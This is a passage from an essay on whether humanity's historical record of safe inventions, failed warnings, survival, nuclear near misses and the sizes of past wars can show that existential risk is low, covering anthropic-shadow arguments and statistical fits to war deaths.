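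Bostrom's urn is another kind of model, in which the danger comes from introducing a technology rather than from living with it. The effect of speed on the total risk then depends on how much it raises the yearly risk. Suppose people will introduce 100 new technologies. If introducing them twice as fast doubles the yearly risk, the total stays the same, because the danger lasts half as long. If it quadruples the yearly risk, perhaps because people have less time to test each one, the total doubles.

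The case for speed also depends on good policy and on safety measures keeping up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves on a fixed timetable, so accelerating the dangerous technology reduces the chance of long-term survival to zero.

They assume that technology directly raises the risk, partly to allow for the view that it has done so throughout history, and they expect safety only if people pay for it. Their optimism therefore doesn't come from the long record of harmless inventions, and their model doesn't support the claim that this record shows the next invention will be safe.

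### Features shared with past catastrophes

Steinhardt, whose count of large catastrophes appeared earlier, argues in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* that the mere presence of technology can't raise the risk far above the base rate, because people have developed many technologies and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale he studies. He says we should look instead for technologies that share properties with the things that did cause catastrophes.

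Steinhardt sorts those causes into a few groups. Some were natural events that were already large, such as droughts. Others were organisms that reproduced and met victims with no defences against them, such as new diseases and invasive species. Still others were coordinated groups of people seeking resources, land or power. He explains that anything with a global effect must either start at that scale or have a way to reach it, such as reproduction or coordination. By this test, an engineered pathogen is worrying because it is a new self-replicator.

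This improves on counting balls because it uses information about the next ball. Bostrom similarly suggests changing his model so that the balls' textures give some clue to their colour.

Steinhardt's claim that no technology has caused such a catastrophe depends on what counts as a cause. The diseases that devastated the Americas after 1492 could not have crossed the Atlantic without ships. Steinhardt says that technology doesn't seem to have been a direct cause of most human catastrophes, but it could still have been an indirect one. If ships count as a cause, at least one technology in the record helped to cause a global catastrophe, though a slow one.

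Nuclear weapons are a good test of Steinhardt's method because they are the clearest case of a technology that greatly increased destructive capacity. Although they don't reproduce or organize themselves, he considers them dangerous because their effects resemble those of natural disasters and because they make the worst possible war worse. Both reasons are sound, but they would have been much less useful in 1940. A forecaster using his list could have seen that an atomic bomb would be a weapon for coordinated groups, but that would not have distinguished it from the tank or the machine gun. To learn that one bomb could destroy a city, she would have needed to understand nuclear fission. Scientists did not seriously study how smoke from burning cities might cool the planet until the 1980s.

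Nielsen recounts that Admiral William Leahy, the most senior American military officer at the end of the Second World War, said "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy and knew the navy's weapons well. But all the explosives he knew released chemical energy, so his experience was a poor guide to a bomb that released nuclear energy.

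Many harmless things also have Steinhardt's properties. Baker's yeast reproduces itself, and a postal service coordinates thousands of people across a continent. To know how much these properties raise the risk, we would have to count both the harmless and the catastrophic technologies that have them. Technologies that both reproduce themselves and coordinate are much rarer, so that combination is probably more informative than either property alone. The method is a good way to decide which technologies to examine first, but we would still need to examine them.

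### Warnings that did not come true

A related argument is based on failed warnings rather than harmless inventions. In a public debate on AI in 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun pointed out that Socrates feared writing would ruin people's memories and that the Catholic Church opposed the printing press. People also thought train passengers would be unable to breathe at 50 kilometres an hour. He recommended the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper cuttings about the supposed dangers of new things. In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen traced the fear of technology back to the myth of Prometheus and argued that this fear inflames emotion when people should be reasoning.

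The implied argument is that people usually overestimate the dangers of new technologies, so they are probably overestimating the dangers of AI. The usual objection is survivorship bias, the mistake of studying only the cases that passed some filter. The list includes writing, printing and trains because they turned out well, but it omits hydrogen airships and the pesticides and food additives that were as harmful as people had feared.

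Scott Alexander's complaint about the coffee story also applies to a whole collection of such stories. If there had been 1,000 warnings about new technologies, someone could easily fill a website with 50 foolish predictions whether 900 of the warnings were false alarms or only 100 were. The website would therefore be almost no evidence about which number is right.

This objection doesn't show that warnings are usually right. Someone could just as easily list 50 disasters that people had predicted, and that list would prove no more than a list of inventions that did no lasting harm.

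A fair list would have to choose warnings without regard to how they turned out. A researcher might collect every warning about a new technology in certain newspapers over a chosen period and then find out what happened. The list would include false alarms and dangers that people ignored, such as leaded petrol. It would also include warnings that people acted on, which are the hardest to classify.

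The ozone layer is the best-known example. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. Countries then phased out the gases, and the worst damage never came. Someone who looked only at the outcome might count the warning about CFCs as a false alarm, like the warnings about trains.

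Bostrom notes that CFCs are also powerful greenhouse gases. He imagines a world in which industry used far more of them and their effect on the climate built up unnoticed. In that case, CFCs might have done much more harm before anyone could stop it.

Suppose a fair list had 200 warnings. Of these, 120 were plainly mistaken, 30 came true, and people acted on the other 50 before any disaster happened. Someone who counted only disasters would call 170 of the 200 warnings, or 85%, false alarms. If all 50 of the warnings that people acted on were correct, the true figure would be 60%. To find where the true figure lies between 60% and 85%, we would have to work out what would have happened in each of those 50 cases if people had done nothing.

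The list should also include reassurances that proved wrong. Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy about twelve years before Hiroshima, and Leahy dismissed the bomb itself. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to release the energy of about 6 million tonnes of TNT, and at most 8 million. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the explosion. As Bostrom describes, the test released 15 million, and its fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

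A fair list would also record how bad each predicted disaster would have been. A warning that writing weakens the memory is little help in judging a warning that a new germ could kill a billion people. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite the historian Thomas Moynihan's view that the idea of humanity destroying itself barely existed 300 years ago. Most old fears about technology were therefore about much smaller harms.

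Warnings that an invention might kill everyone are few and mostly recent. Some physicists worried that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Others later considered whether a particle accelerator could start a reaction that converted the Earth into an exotic form of matter. In both cases, calculations indicated that the disaster would not happen, and it didn't. A list of such warnings can contain only false alarms, disasters that people prevented and dangers that have not yet struck, because a correct warning that people ignored would have left nobody to record it.

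## Whether survivors can trust their own record

Anyone who checks whether humanity has died out will find that it hasn't, however high the risk was. A record without extinction may therefore be guaranteed, in which case it seems to prove nothing about the risk. The cases are selected because only survivors can check the record, whereas in a collection of failed warnings, a person chooses them. If this objection is right, 200,000 years without extinction may be poor evidence even about the risk from asteroids.

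### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, expressed the objection as a simple mathematical model. The anthropic shadow is the set of histories in which catastrophes left no observers to look back. They argue that people who estimate risks from past frequencies will systematically underestimate the risk of catastrophes that leave no survivors. Ćirković (2007) had already used the same model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*.

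Suppose that in some long period there is a probability P of a catastrophe, such as an enormous volcanic eruption, and a probability Q that humanity survives it. There is no catastrophe with probability 1 − P, and a catastrophe with survivors with probability PQ. In the remaining cases nobody is left. Among the histories that still contain people, the share with a catastrophe in the past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

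Suppose 1,000 planets like the Earth each have a probability P = 0.5 of an eruption, and people survive an eruption with probability Q = 0.1. About 500 planets have no eruption, and people survive on about 50 of the other 500. Geologists on the 550 inhabited planets will find traces of an eruption on only 50, or 9%. If they take 9% as the probability of an eruption, their estimate is too low by a factor of 5.5. In general the factor is (1 − P + PQ)/Q.

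| Chance of surviving the catastrophe (Q) | Share of survivors who find one in their past, when P = 0.5 | Factor by which that share is too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 47% | 1.06 |
| 0.5 | 33% | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 5.5 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0 | 0% | infinite |

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. If the catastrophe always kills everyone, anyone alive to check will find no record of one, whether P is one in a million or 99%. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history gives no basis for confidence about such events. According to Ćirković, a huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but we could not find traces of one that happened yesterday and prevented us from existing.

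### How long observers take to appear

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how far this could distort their bounds on natural extinction. A species must survive for some time before it can date fossils and estimate its own extinction rate. If that always takes 200,000 years, every species that makes the estimate will have survived at least that long. They therefore considered only histories in which humanity survives long enough to make the estimate, and asked how probable a 200,000-year record would be in those histories at each extinction rate.

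The answer depends on how the wait is modelled, so four models were tried. In the simplest, the ability depends on one chance event that is equally likely every year, such as a mutation that makes complex language possible. In the second, the event becomes more likely over time, perhaps because the population grows. The third requires several chance events in sequence. In the fourth, the ability always takes the same number of years to appear.

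With a single event of constant probability, the bounds hardly move. If the event usually happens quickly, they stay where they were. If it is extremely rare, the relative likelihood of an extinction rate μ after t years rises from e^(−μt) to at most

e^(−μt) × (1 + μt)

This loosens the bound of 1 in 87,000 a year to about 1 in 51,000, and the cautious bound of 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000. Making the event even rarer can't loosen either bound further.

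The shift is small because people who survive a high risk by luck have usually been exposed to it only briefly. Suppose that species like ours typically died out after 1,000 years, and that the ability to study the past took a million years on average to develop. Only about 1 species in 1,000 would develop it before dying out, and those few would have taken about 1,000 years, since nearly all the slower ones would be extinct. They would therefore find about 1,000 years of history behind them, far less than the 200,000 we find.

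A series of rare events lengthens the wait, because each adds roughly the typical time to extinction. Two events would give the lucky species in the example a history of about 2,000 years. At an extinction rate of 1 in 14,000 a year, a 200,000-year history would look ordinary only after about 14 rare events in a row.

If observers always need τ years to appear, only the years after that count as evidence of a low extinction rate. The relative likelihood of an extinction rate μ becomes e^(−μ(t − τ)), where t is the length of humanity's record. With a wait of 195,000 years, only 5,000 years of that record count. An extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year would then have a relative likelihood of 61%, so we couldn't exclude it.

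Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find a fixed or nearly fixed wait implausible, since chance affects almost every biological and cultural process. At an extinction rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million, though they give it as 1 in 200 million. If luck on that scale explains our record, then developing science early must be about as improbable, because otherwise most observers would be early ones with short histories. Developing writing and science within 10,000 years of the first modern humans may be very unlikely, but putting the odds at one in hundreds of millions seems far too confident.

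They also point out that human groups developed at very different speeds. Art, ornaments and finely made blades became widespread in Europe and western Asia about 45,000 years ago, but some people in Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago. Farming, however, began independently in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which could suggest that the climate set the timing. But there was an earlier warm period about 125,000 years ago, and if people could have started farming then, the time it took to develop farming was not fixed.

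### Whether survival itself counts as evidence

Teruji Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks even this small correction is a mistake. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024), he argues that the shadow appears only if we leave out half of the evidence. Humanity's survival is a reason to think deadly events are rare, and this exactly cancels the bias in the survivors' record.

We can check the cancellation with the numbers from the volcano example. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11, and humanity survives each eruption with probability 0.1. People look back over 11 periods and find one eruption.

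| Evidence | Probability if the chance is 1/2 | Probability if the chance is 1/11 | Which it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| The record has one eruption, given that humanity survived | 39% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Someone who takes survival for granted will use only the middle row and conclude that eruptions are much more common than they look. Once we include survival in the evidence, it favours the frequency that people observed. Thomas compares the mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a patient relies on a medical test and forgets how common the disease is.

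Thomas treats the extreme case, in which every eruption is fatal, in the same way. He compares a long history without fatal eruptions to a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row. Someone who sees those tosses should conclude that heads is very improbable. The observed frequency of zero is probably a slight underestimate, but the tosses are still useful evidence.

The obvious objection is that we could have seen the coin land heads, but nobody on Earth could have found evidence of a past eruption that had ended all life here. Thomas answers by imagining Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who studies Earth's history from Mars and would be alive whatever happened here. Jill could have found that a volcano had ended life on Earth. She finds that life survived, and everyone agrees that she should lower her estimate of the risk. Jack knows the same history. The only relevant difference is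 that he knows he is Jack, and Thomas sees no reason why that should be evidence about volcanoes.

The disagreement is therefore about how to treat our own existence. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume from the start that humanity lasted long enough to produce observers, and ask only what the length of the record adds. Thomas treats the existence of observers as part of the evidence. The probability of everything we know is then e^(−μt), the probability of surviving this long at extinction rate μ, multiplied by the probability that observers would have appeared by now, given survival. The second factor is the same for every extinction rate, so it drops out of the comparison and the original bounds return, even if the wait for observers is fixed.

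Either treatment can be right, depending on how we found the case. Thomas imagines a researcher who finds ten 100-year-olds on a Mediterranean diet, none of whom has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, because he would have found ten such people whatever the diet's effect. If he had chosen the ten at random when they were young, and all had reached 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. Those who believe in the anthropic shadow think that humanity is like the people found at 100. Thomas warns against relying on either comparison without working through the probabilities.

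Toby Crisford had made a similar case in a forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022), using a practical test. Suppose you have to play Russian roulette with one of two guns, chosen at random. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and must play a second round with either gun. People who keep the same gun survive both rounds about 50% of the time, and people who switch survive both about 0.1% of the time. So you should keep the gun, which you would have no reason to do if surviving were not evidence that it is the safer one. This seems to me the best reason to count survival as evidence, because it doesn't depend on how we interpret probability.

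### Replies to Thomas

Much of the public argument about Thomas's paper took place in a forum discussion that Rose (2024) opened under the same title. Will Howard objected there that the survivors of a deadly game will always conclude that the game is safe. He withdrew the objection after simulating such a game and finding that the players who trusted their record had the best strategy, because most survivors are in the safer games.

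Lukas Finnveden found a case in which a small difference remains under the self-sampling assumption. *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (Neal 2006) describes this assumption as reasoning as if one were picked at random from all the observers in a suitable reference class. Suppose two planets face the same risk per period, which is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/10. After one period of survival, the ordinary calculation lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 36%, while self-sampling lowers it to 39%. A full anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%. Finnveden finds the self-sampling assumption unreasonable, and he came to accept another participant's view that the difference comes from a more general tendency of self-sampling to favour worlds with few observers.

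Jessica Taylor's post *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too* (2023) applies the question to a human-made danger. Suppose a cold war has either a 99% or a 10% chance of ending humanity, and the two are equally likely beforehand. For survivors, the probability that the risk was 99% falls from 50% to about 1%. Self-sampling gives the same answer as long as the two kinds of world have equal populations before the war and equal populations after it.

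Crisford did find that the full anthropic shadow returns if there are a great many inhabited planets and we count ourselves only among observers who live at the same point in their planet's history as we do. He objects that nobody can say what "the same point" means for alien life, and that a conclusion which depends on such a narrow choice deserves little weight.

Scott Alexander raised a harder question in the forum discussion. Most planets can't support life, and we explain why we live on one that can by saying that observers could not be anywhere else. He asked why, if selection makes habitable conditions look more common than they are, it can't also make deadly ones look rarer. The reply was that our existence is a biased sample of planets in general, so we can't conclude from it that most planets are hospitable, but the longer life lasts here, the more reason we have to think that this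 one is. Ćirković's 2007 paper is well supported in this respect, since its main claim is that the Earth's past can't tell us how often catastrophes strike living planets across the galaxy.

The wider dispute is unresolved. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026), which asks whether the existence of life supports theories with many parallel histories, acknowledges that its argument fails if we must take life for granted. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) propose using all of an observer's evidence while allowing that this evidence could have been different. They report that the choice of reference class then does not affect the substantive conclusions, provided the class is large enough. This counts against using a narrow reference class to defend the anthropic shadow.

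### Looking for evidence elsewhere

We can also try to avoid the problem with evidence we would have found whether or not the Earth had been lucky. *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) does this for disasters that would destroy or sterilize a whole planet. Such a disaster might turn the planet into a black hole, or into the exotic matter that people feared particle accelerators would create. No other planet in the solar system has suffered this in 4.6 billion years. Neither have the planets that astronomers have watched pass in front of other stars, and many stars are more than 10 billion years old.

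This test doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached, because nobody could see it happen to another planet and survive. Tegmark and Bostrom instead use the Earth's age. Habitable planets began to form long before ours did. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last long, and almost all observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If the average time to destruction were 1.1 billion years, an observer would have only a 0.1% chance of living on a planet that formed that late or later. They conclude that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years.

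In *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date*, the physicist Adrian Kent criticized the short version of this argument, which *Nature* had published. If the risk is constant, a planet's chance of surviving its first 4.6 billion years is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date is not evidence about the risk. The argument works only for a catastrophe that would also have stopped the planet from forming. An asteroid that passed through before the planet existed would not have done so. The extended paper, which thanks Kent for finding loopholes in an earlier version, relies on the formation date mainly for vacuum decay. His objection is much weaker there, because an early decay would have left no place for the Earth to form.

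Kent's other criticism still applies. Tegmark and Bostrom put the yearly risk that a particle accelerator destroys the Earth below 1 in 10^12, because natural collisions would set off such a disaster at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would. Kent replies that, on the most cautious assumptions, the report they rely on supports a factor of only 10. Combined with their own limit for natural disasters, that gives a yearly limit of 1 in 10^10 for accelerators. He also disputes that 1 in 10^12 is reassuringly small when the loss would include all future generations.

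Particle accelerators are unusual among inventions because similar collisions have occurred in nature for billions of years. Nothing in nature resembles an arsenal of hydrogen bombs, and nobody has observed another technological civilization whose fate we could add to our own record. Tegmark and Bostrom say their bound doesn't cover nuclear war or engineered microbes.

### Which records are affected

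How far selection could mislead us depends on Q, the chance that someone is left to look back. Human extinction is the extreme case, because Q is zero. A permanent collapse comes close, because any survivors who never developed science again couldn't date fossils and work out the risk.

Survivorship bias barely affects the record of events that leave many survivors, such as the Black Death and the An Lushan rebellion. If a catastrophe has a 99.9% chance of leaving people who can record it, the correction for this bias is about 0.1%, far smaller than the errors that lost documents and exaggerated death tolls cause in Steinhardt's count. The bias only partly affects the record of inventions, because Bostrom's black balls include technologies that kill 15% of humanity, which would leave the other 85% to record what happened.

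The dispute makes little difference for human self-destruction before industry, because people then probably lacked the means to kill everyone. It matters more once people have the means, but only for disasters that would leave no survivors. A nuclear war in the past 80 years might well have left many survivors, who would have known that it had happened.

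## What the years since 1945 add

Because a nuclear war would probably have left survivors, the years without one since Nagasaki are evidence about the risk, but there are only 81 of them.

### What survival alone is worth

Suppose that someone in August 1945 gave equal odds to two hypotheses. On one, the risk of existential catastrophe from human activity was now 10% a century, and on the other it was almost zero. If it was almost zero, 81 years without a catastrophe were practically certain. If it was 10% a century, their probability was 0.9^0.81, or 91.8%. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the 10% hypothesis is now

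0.5 × 0.918 / (0.5 × 0.918 + 0.5 × 1) = 47.9%

Eighty-one years of survival therefore lower it from 50% to about 48%, and lower the estimated risk from 5% a century to 4.8%. Survival counts for more against higher risks:

| Risk per century on the dangerous hypothesis | Chance of surviving 81 years | Probability of that hypothesis now, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.2% | 49.8% |
| 10% | 91.8% | 47.9% |
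| 50% | 57% | 36% |
| 90% | 15% | 13% |

The same years are better evidence about nuclear war than about extinction, because people have suggested higher rates for nuclear war. At Hellman's rate of 1% a year, the chance of 81 years without a failure of deterrence was 44%. Someone who began with even odds between that rate and almost no risk should now give Hellman's rate a probability of 31%.

Pinker draws a stronger conclusion in *Frequently Asked Questions about The Better Angels of Our Nature*. Nuclear weapons had then gone unused for 67 years, and he thought this showed that the likelihood of their use was "probably very small". By the one-in-ten standard, 67 years without use rule out only annual risks above 3.4%. His argument works better against the people he was answering, who thought that blundering politicians and trigger-happy generals were always on the verge of war. If the risk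 had been 10% a year, the chance of 67 years without nuclear use would have been less than 1 in 1,000.

### Four near misses

In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, and blockaded the island. Two men who took part in the American deliberations later gave very different estimates of the risk of war. Beckstead and Ord quote President Kennedy's remark that the chance had seemed to him "somewhere between one out of three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that the risk had been small, though still much too large for comfort.

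Later evidence supports both of them. Kennedy did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons, which they might have used against an American invasion. The crews of the American destroyers that dropped practice depth charges on a Soviet submarine did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. One officer on board later said that the captain had wanted to fire it, though some of his colleagues disputed this. On the other side, Pinker cites archival research showing that both governments were desperate to end the crisis and offered greater concessions than they had to.

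The other famous cases are false alarms. On 9 November 1979, screens at American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Fighters took off, and the president's emergency command plane took off without him. Within minutes, officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Software that simulated an attack for an exercise had got into the live warning system. In June 1980, a faulty computer chip caused more false warnings. The system tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages that reported zero missiles, and the chip changed some of the zeros to twos.

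Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he later said he had not been certain. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the false alarm.

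In 1981, the US Department of Defense published a list of 32 accidents with American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, such as crashes of bombers carrying them. People sometimes mistakenly cite it as a list of occasions when nuclear war nearly began. In one accident, in 1961, a B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government weapons engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented one of them from exploding. None of the 32 accidents caused a nuclear explosion, so by the one-in-ten standard the chance of one was below about 7% per accident. That figure is useful for judging the safety of bombs, but not much help in judging how easily a crisis or a false alarm could start a war.

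### Danger or working safeguards

A near miss can be evidence that war almost happened or that the safeguards worked. Pinker takes the more reassuring view, citing a comparison by the political scientist John Mueller. Mueller compares a crisis to a ladder, because leaders grew more frightened with every rung and looked for a way back down. People often imagine an escalator instead, on which one misstep carries leaders all the way to nuclear war.

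The choice matters because the yearly risk of war from such episodes is their frequency multiplied by the chance that each one ends in war. The four episodes above average about one every 20 years. The risk was about 1.6% a year if each had a 1 in 3 chance of ending in war, the low end of Kennedy's range, and about 0.005% a year if each had a 1 in 1,000 chance.

All four episodes ended peacefully, which slightly favours the lower figure. If each had a 1 in 3 chance of leading to war, the chance of getting through all four was 20%. At 1 in 1,000 it was 99.6%, so the likelihood ratio is about 5. A longer list of near misses would not raise the estimate of total risk. By the one-in-ten standard, four peaceful endings are consistent with a chance of war of up to 44% per episode, while twenty are consistent with at most 11%. Anyone who claims there were dozens of near misses therefore has to accept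 that most of them had a small chance of leading to war.

To do better, we need to know how many safeguards were left when each episode stopped. Suppose an alarm must get past three safeguards to start a war, and each safeguard independently fails one time in ten. Of 1,000 alarms, about 900 will stop at the first safeguard, 90 at the second and 9 at the third, and one will start a war. If historians find nine alarms that stopped at the last safeguard and hundreds that stopped earlier, the system is working as designed. If only twenty stopped earlier, the early safeguards are failing far too often. This count is difficult because dramatic failures are more likely to become public, and much of the evidence is still secret.

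It also matters what kept each false alarm from escalating. In 1979, officers compared the warning with other sensors, a routine check that should work whoever is on duty. In 1983, much depended on one man's judgment, although his superiors would still have had to believe the warning and act on it. We would need to know how often other officers in his position would have made the same choice.

The safeguards are also not fully independent. A crisis puts more forces on alert, which creates more opportunities for accidents, and it makes a false warning easier to believe. After the 1979 alarm, the American military built a separate facility for testing its warning software, which is evidence of learning. But the alarms of June 1980 had a different cause, and came from a feature meant to keep the system reliable.

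### Whether the long peace shows a change

No two great powers have fought a major war directly against each other since the Korean War, and historians call the period since 1945 the "long peace". If the long peace shows that large wars have become less likely, it is also evidence that nuclear war is less likely. But it is hard to tell whether it shows this, because deaths in war follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few enormous wars account for most of the total.

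Human heights do not have a heavy tail, since nobody is even twice as tall as the average adult. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines heights with the same average but a heavy tail. About 180 million Americans would then be 17 centimetres tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone who measured these people one by one would find a long run of tiny ones and could easily conclude that giants did not exist.

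For wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the probability of a war with x deaths is roughly proportional to x^(−1.53). Raising the minimum number of deaths tenfold therefore leaves about 30% as many wars. Of 51 wars above the 7,061 threshold, we would expect about 15 to be at least ten times as deadly as the threshold, 4 at least a hundred times and 1 at least a thousand times.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2018) tested whether the long peace was more than a chance run of small wars. His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He classed the deadliest quarter, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths, as large. There were 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, and 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

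He then simulated histories with no underlying change in the size of wars. Each kept the wars' real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the real sizes. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940, so the long peace could easily have occurred by chance.

That test allows the peaceful stretch to fall anywhere in the 181 years, which is fair if people singled out the post-war period only because it was peaceful. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, compares choosing a period this way to the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints the target around the holes. But the arrival of nuclear weapons is a reason to single out 1945 whatever happened afterwards. At the average rate, a 64-year period would have 8 or 9 large wars, and a rough calculation gives about a 1 in 8 chance of 5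 or fewer in one particular period. This is stronger evidence of a change than the 62% result, but it is still weak.

Clauset also estimated how long the peace would have to last to be convincing. If large wars kept starting at the post-war rate, the pattern would take about 100 years from 2003 to fall outside 95% of the simulations. In an interview with Nautilus, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years. Having no large wars at all after 2003 would shorten the wait by only a few decades. If nothing has changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War in the next 100 years is about 43%.

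With only 95 wars, Clauset's test could miss a real improvement, and he says only that any change can't have been dramatic. He finds it mysterious that the pattern stayed so stable while population, trade and weapons changed so much. One explanation he offers is that Europe became more peaceful while other regions became less so. Other researchers do find a change. *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, a 2020 study of war sizes, cites work that places possible turning points around 1950 and in 1965.

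### Cirillo and Taleb against Pinker

Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence of many kinds has declined. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) responded in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* by analysing 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years that each killed more than 3,000 people. Wars that killed at least 5 million people began about 93 years apart on average. If such wars start at random at that rate, the chance of a sixty-year gap is about 52%, so sixty years without one prove very little. When they scaled past deaths up to today's population, which is closer to Pinker's way of counting, the average wait fell to 35 years and the chance of a sixty-year gap to about 18%.

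Cirillo and Taleb also argue that the average death toll of recorded wars understates how deadly war is. If a valley has a 1 in 500 chance each year of a flood that kills 10,000 people, the true average is 20 deaths a year, but about 82% of centuries will have no such flood. For the same reason, they estimate that the true average for large wars is about twice the average of the wars on record.

Taleb writes in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)* that almost any later record looks like a decline if the count starts with the Second World War. He simulated the wars after 1945 on the assumption that the underlying process had not changed, and found that chance alone could easily have produced the real drop.

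In *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb quote the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in 1858 that war was plainly declining, since Britain had recently enjoyed nearly forty years of peace. The First World War began 56 years later. Cirillo and Taleb conclude that "we cannot say" whether war has become less likely, which is also a reason not to claim that nothing has changed.

In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker had already replied to an earlier version of Taleb's criticism. He says the long peace is a fact about the past, not a forecast, and that he repeatedly denies in his book that great violence has become impossible. He also relies on more than the number of peaceful years. Countries had cut conscription and spent a smaller share of their income on their armed forces, conquest had almost vanished, and rich countries no longer planned for war with one another. Scholars had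 noticed many of these changes decades earlier, so they were not invented afterwards to explain a run of luck.

This is his best argument, because Cirillo and Taleb's death counts don't include the causes of war. Clauset agrees that a model that included them might detect a change sooner. But some of the evidence has weakened since Pinker wrote in 2012. He listed a Russian invasion of Europe among the wars that had become less likely, and Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine ten years later.

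Pinker also accepts that war could have become less likely while the worst possible war became more destructive. If the chance of a war between great powers fell by half, but each such war became ten times as likely to kill a tenth of humanity, the overall risk of such a loss would be five times as high. So even a real decline in war would not show that the risk of catastrophe is low.

### Curves fitted to past wars

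Like Steinhardt's curve for large catastrophes, a curve fitted to past wars can be extended to wars much worse than any so far. This assumes that ordinary and catastrophic wars follow the same pattern. *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations* attributes this idea to the physicist Lewis Fry Richardson. Clauset was testing Richardson's work on the sizes of wars.

In *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* (2024), Vasco Grilo applied the method to the share of humanity that died in conflicts in each year from 1400 to 2000. In the worst year, the share was just under 1%. He fitted a power law to the 32 worst years and extended it to 100%, which gave an annual chance of extinction of about 9 in a trillion.

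Other fits give very different answers:

| Method | Chance of extinction per year |
|---|---|
| Power law fitted to the 32 worst years | 1 in 111 billion |
| Power law fitted to years in which at least 0.1% of humanity died | about 1 in 100,000 |
| Stephen Clare's power law, fitted to a different set of wars | 1 in 8,000 |
| Generalized Pareto distribution, fitted to the worst tenth of years | 1 in 2,900 |
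| 95th percentile of all the curves that Grilo tried on those years | 1 in 20 |

Grilo rightly dismisses the last figure, since people could hardly have survived 600 years of it. He prefers the 32 worst years because ordinary years are weaker evidence about extreme ones. That is sensible, but it leaves very little data. His worst years fall in the first half of the seventeenth century, during the Thirty Years' War, so many of the 32 may belong to one conflict.

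The years around 1630 are also the worst only because of a correction for missing records, which multiplies the deaths recorded then by about 12. The correction is based on a guess by Peter Brecke, who compiled the data, about what share of deaths the records include. He said his guess was hardly better than a wild one. Without the correction, the worst years are those of the two world wars.

The larger problem is that the data contain no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons. If a statistician in 1900 had fitted a curve to the number of people killed in each horse-drawn carriage accident, a single accident that killed 500 people would have looked astronomically improbable. That would have been right for carriages but not for later forms of transport, as in 1977, when two jumbo jets collided on a runway in Tenerife and 583 people died.

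Grilo replies that weapons also improved between 1400 and 2000, and that the curve still gives a tiny risk. But the data on death tolls can reflect only weapons that people used, such as machine guns and bombers, so they can't reflect hydrogen bombs, which have never killed anyone in a war.

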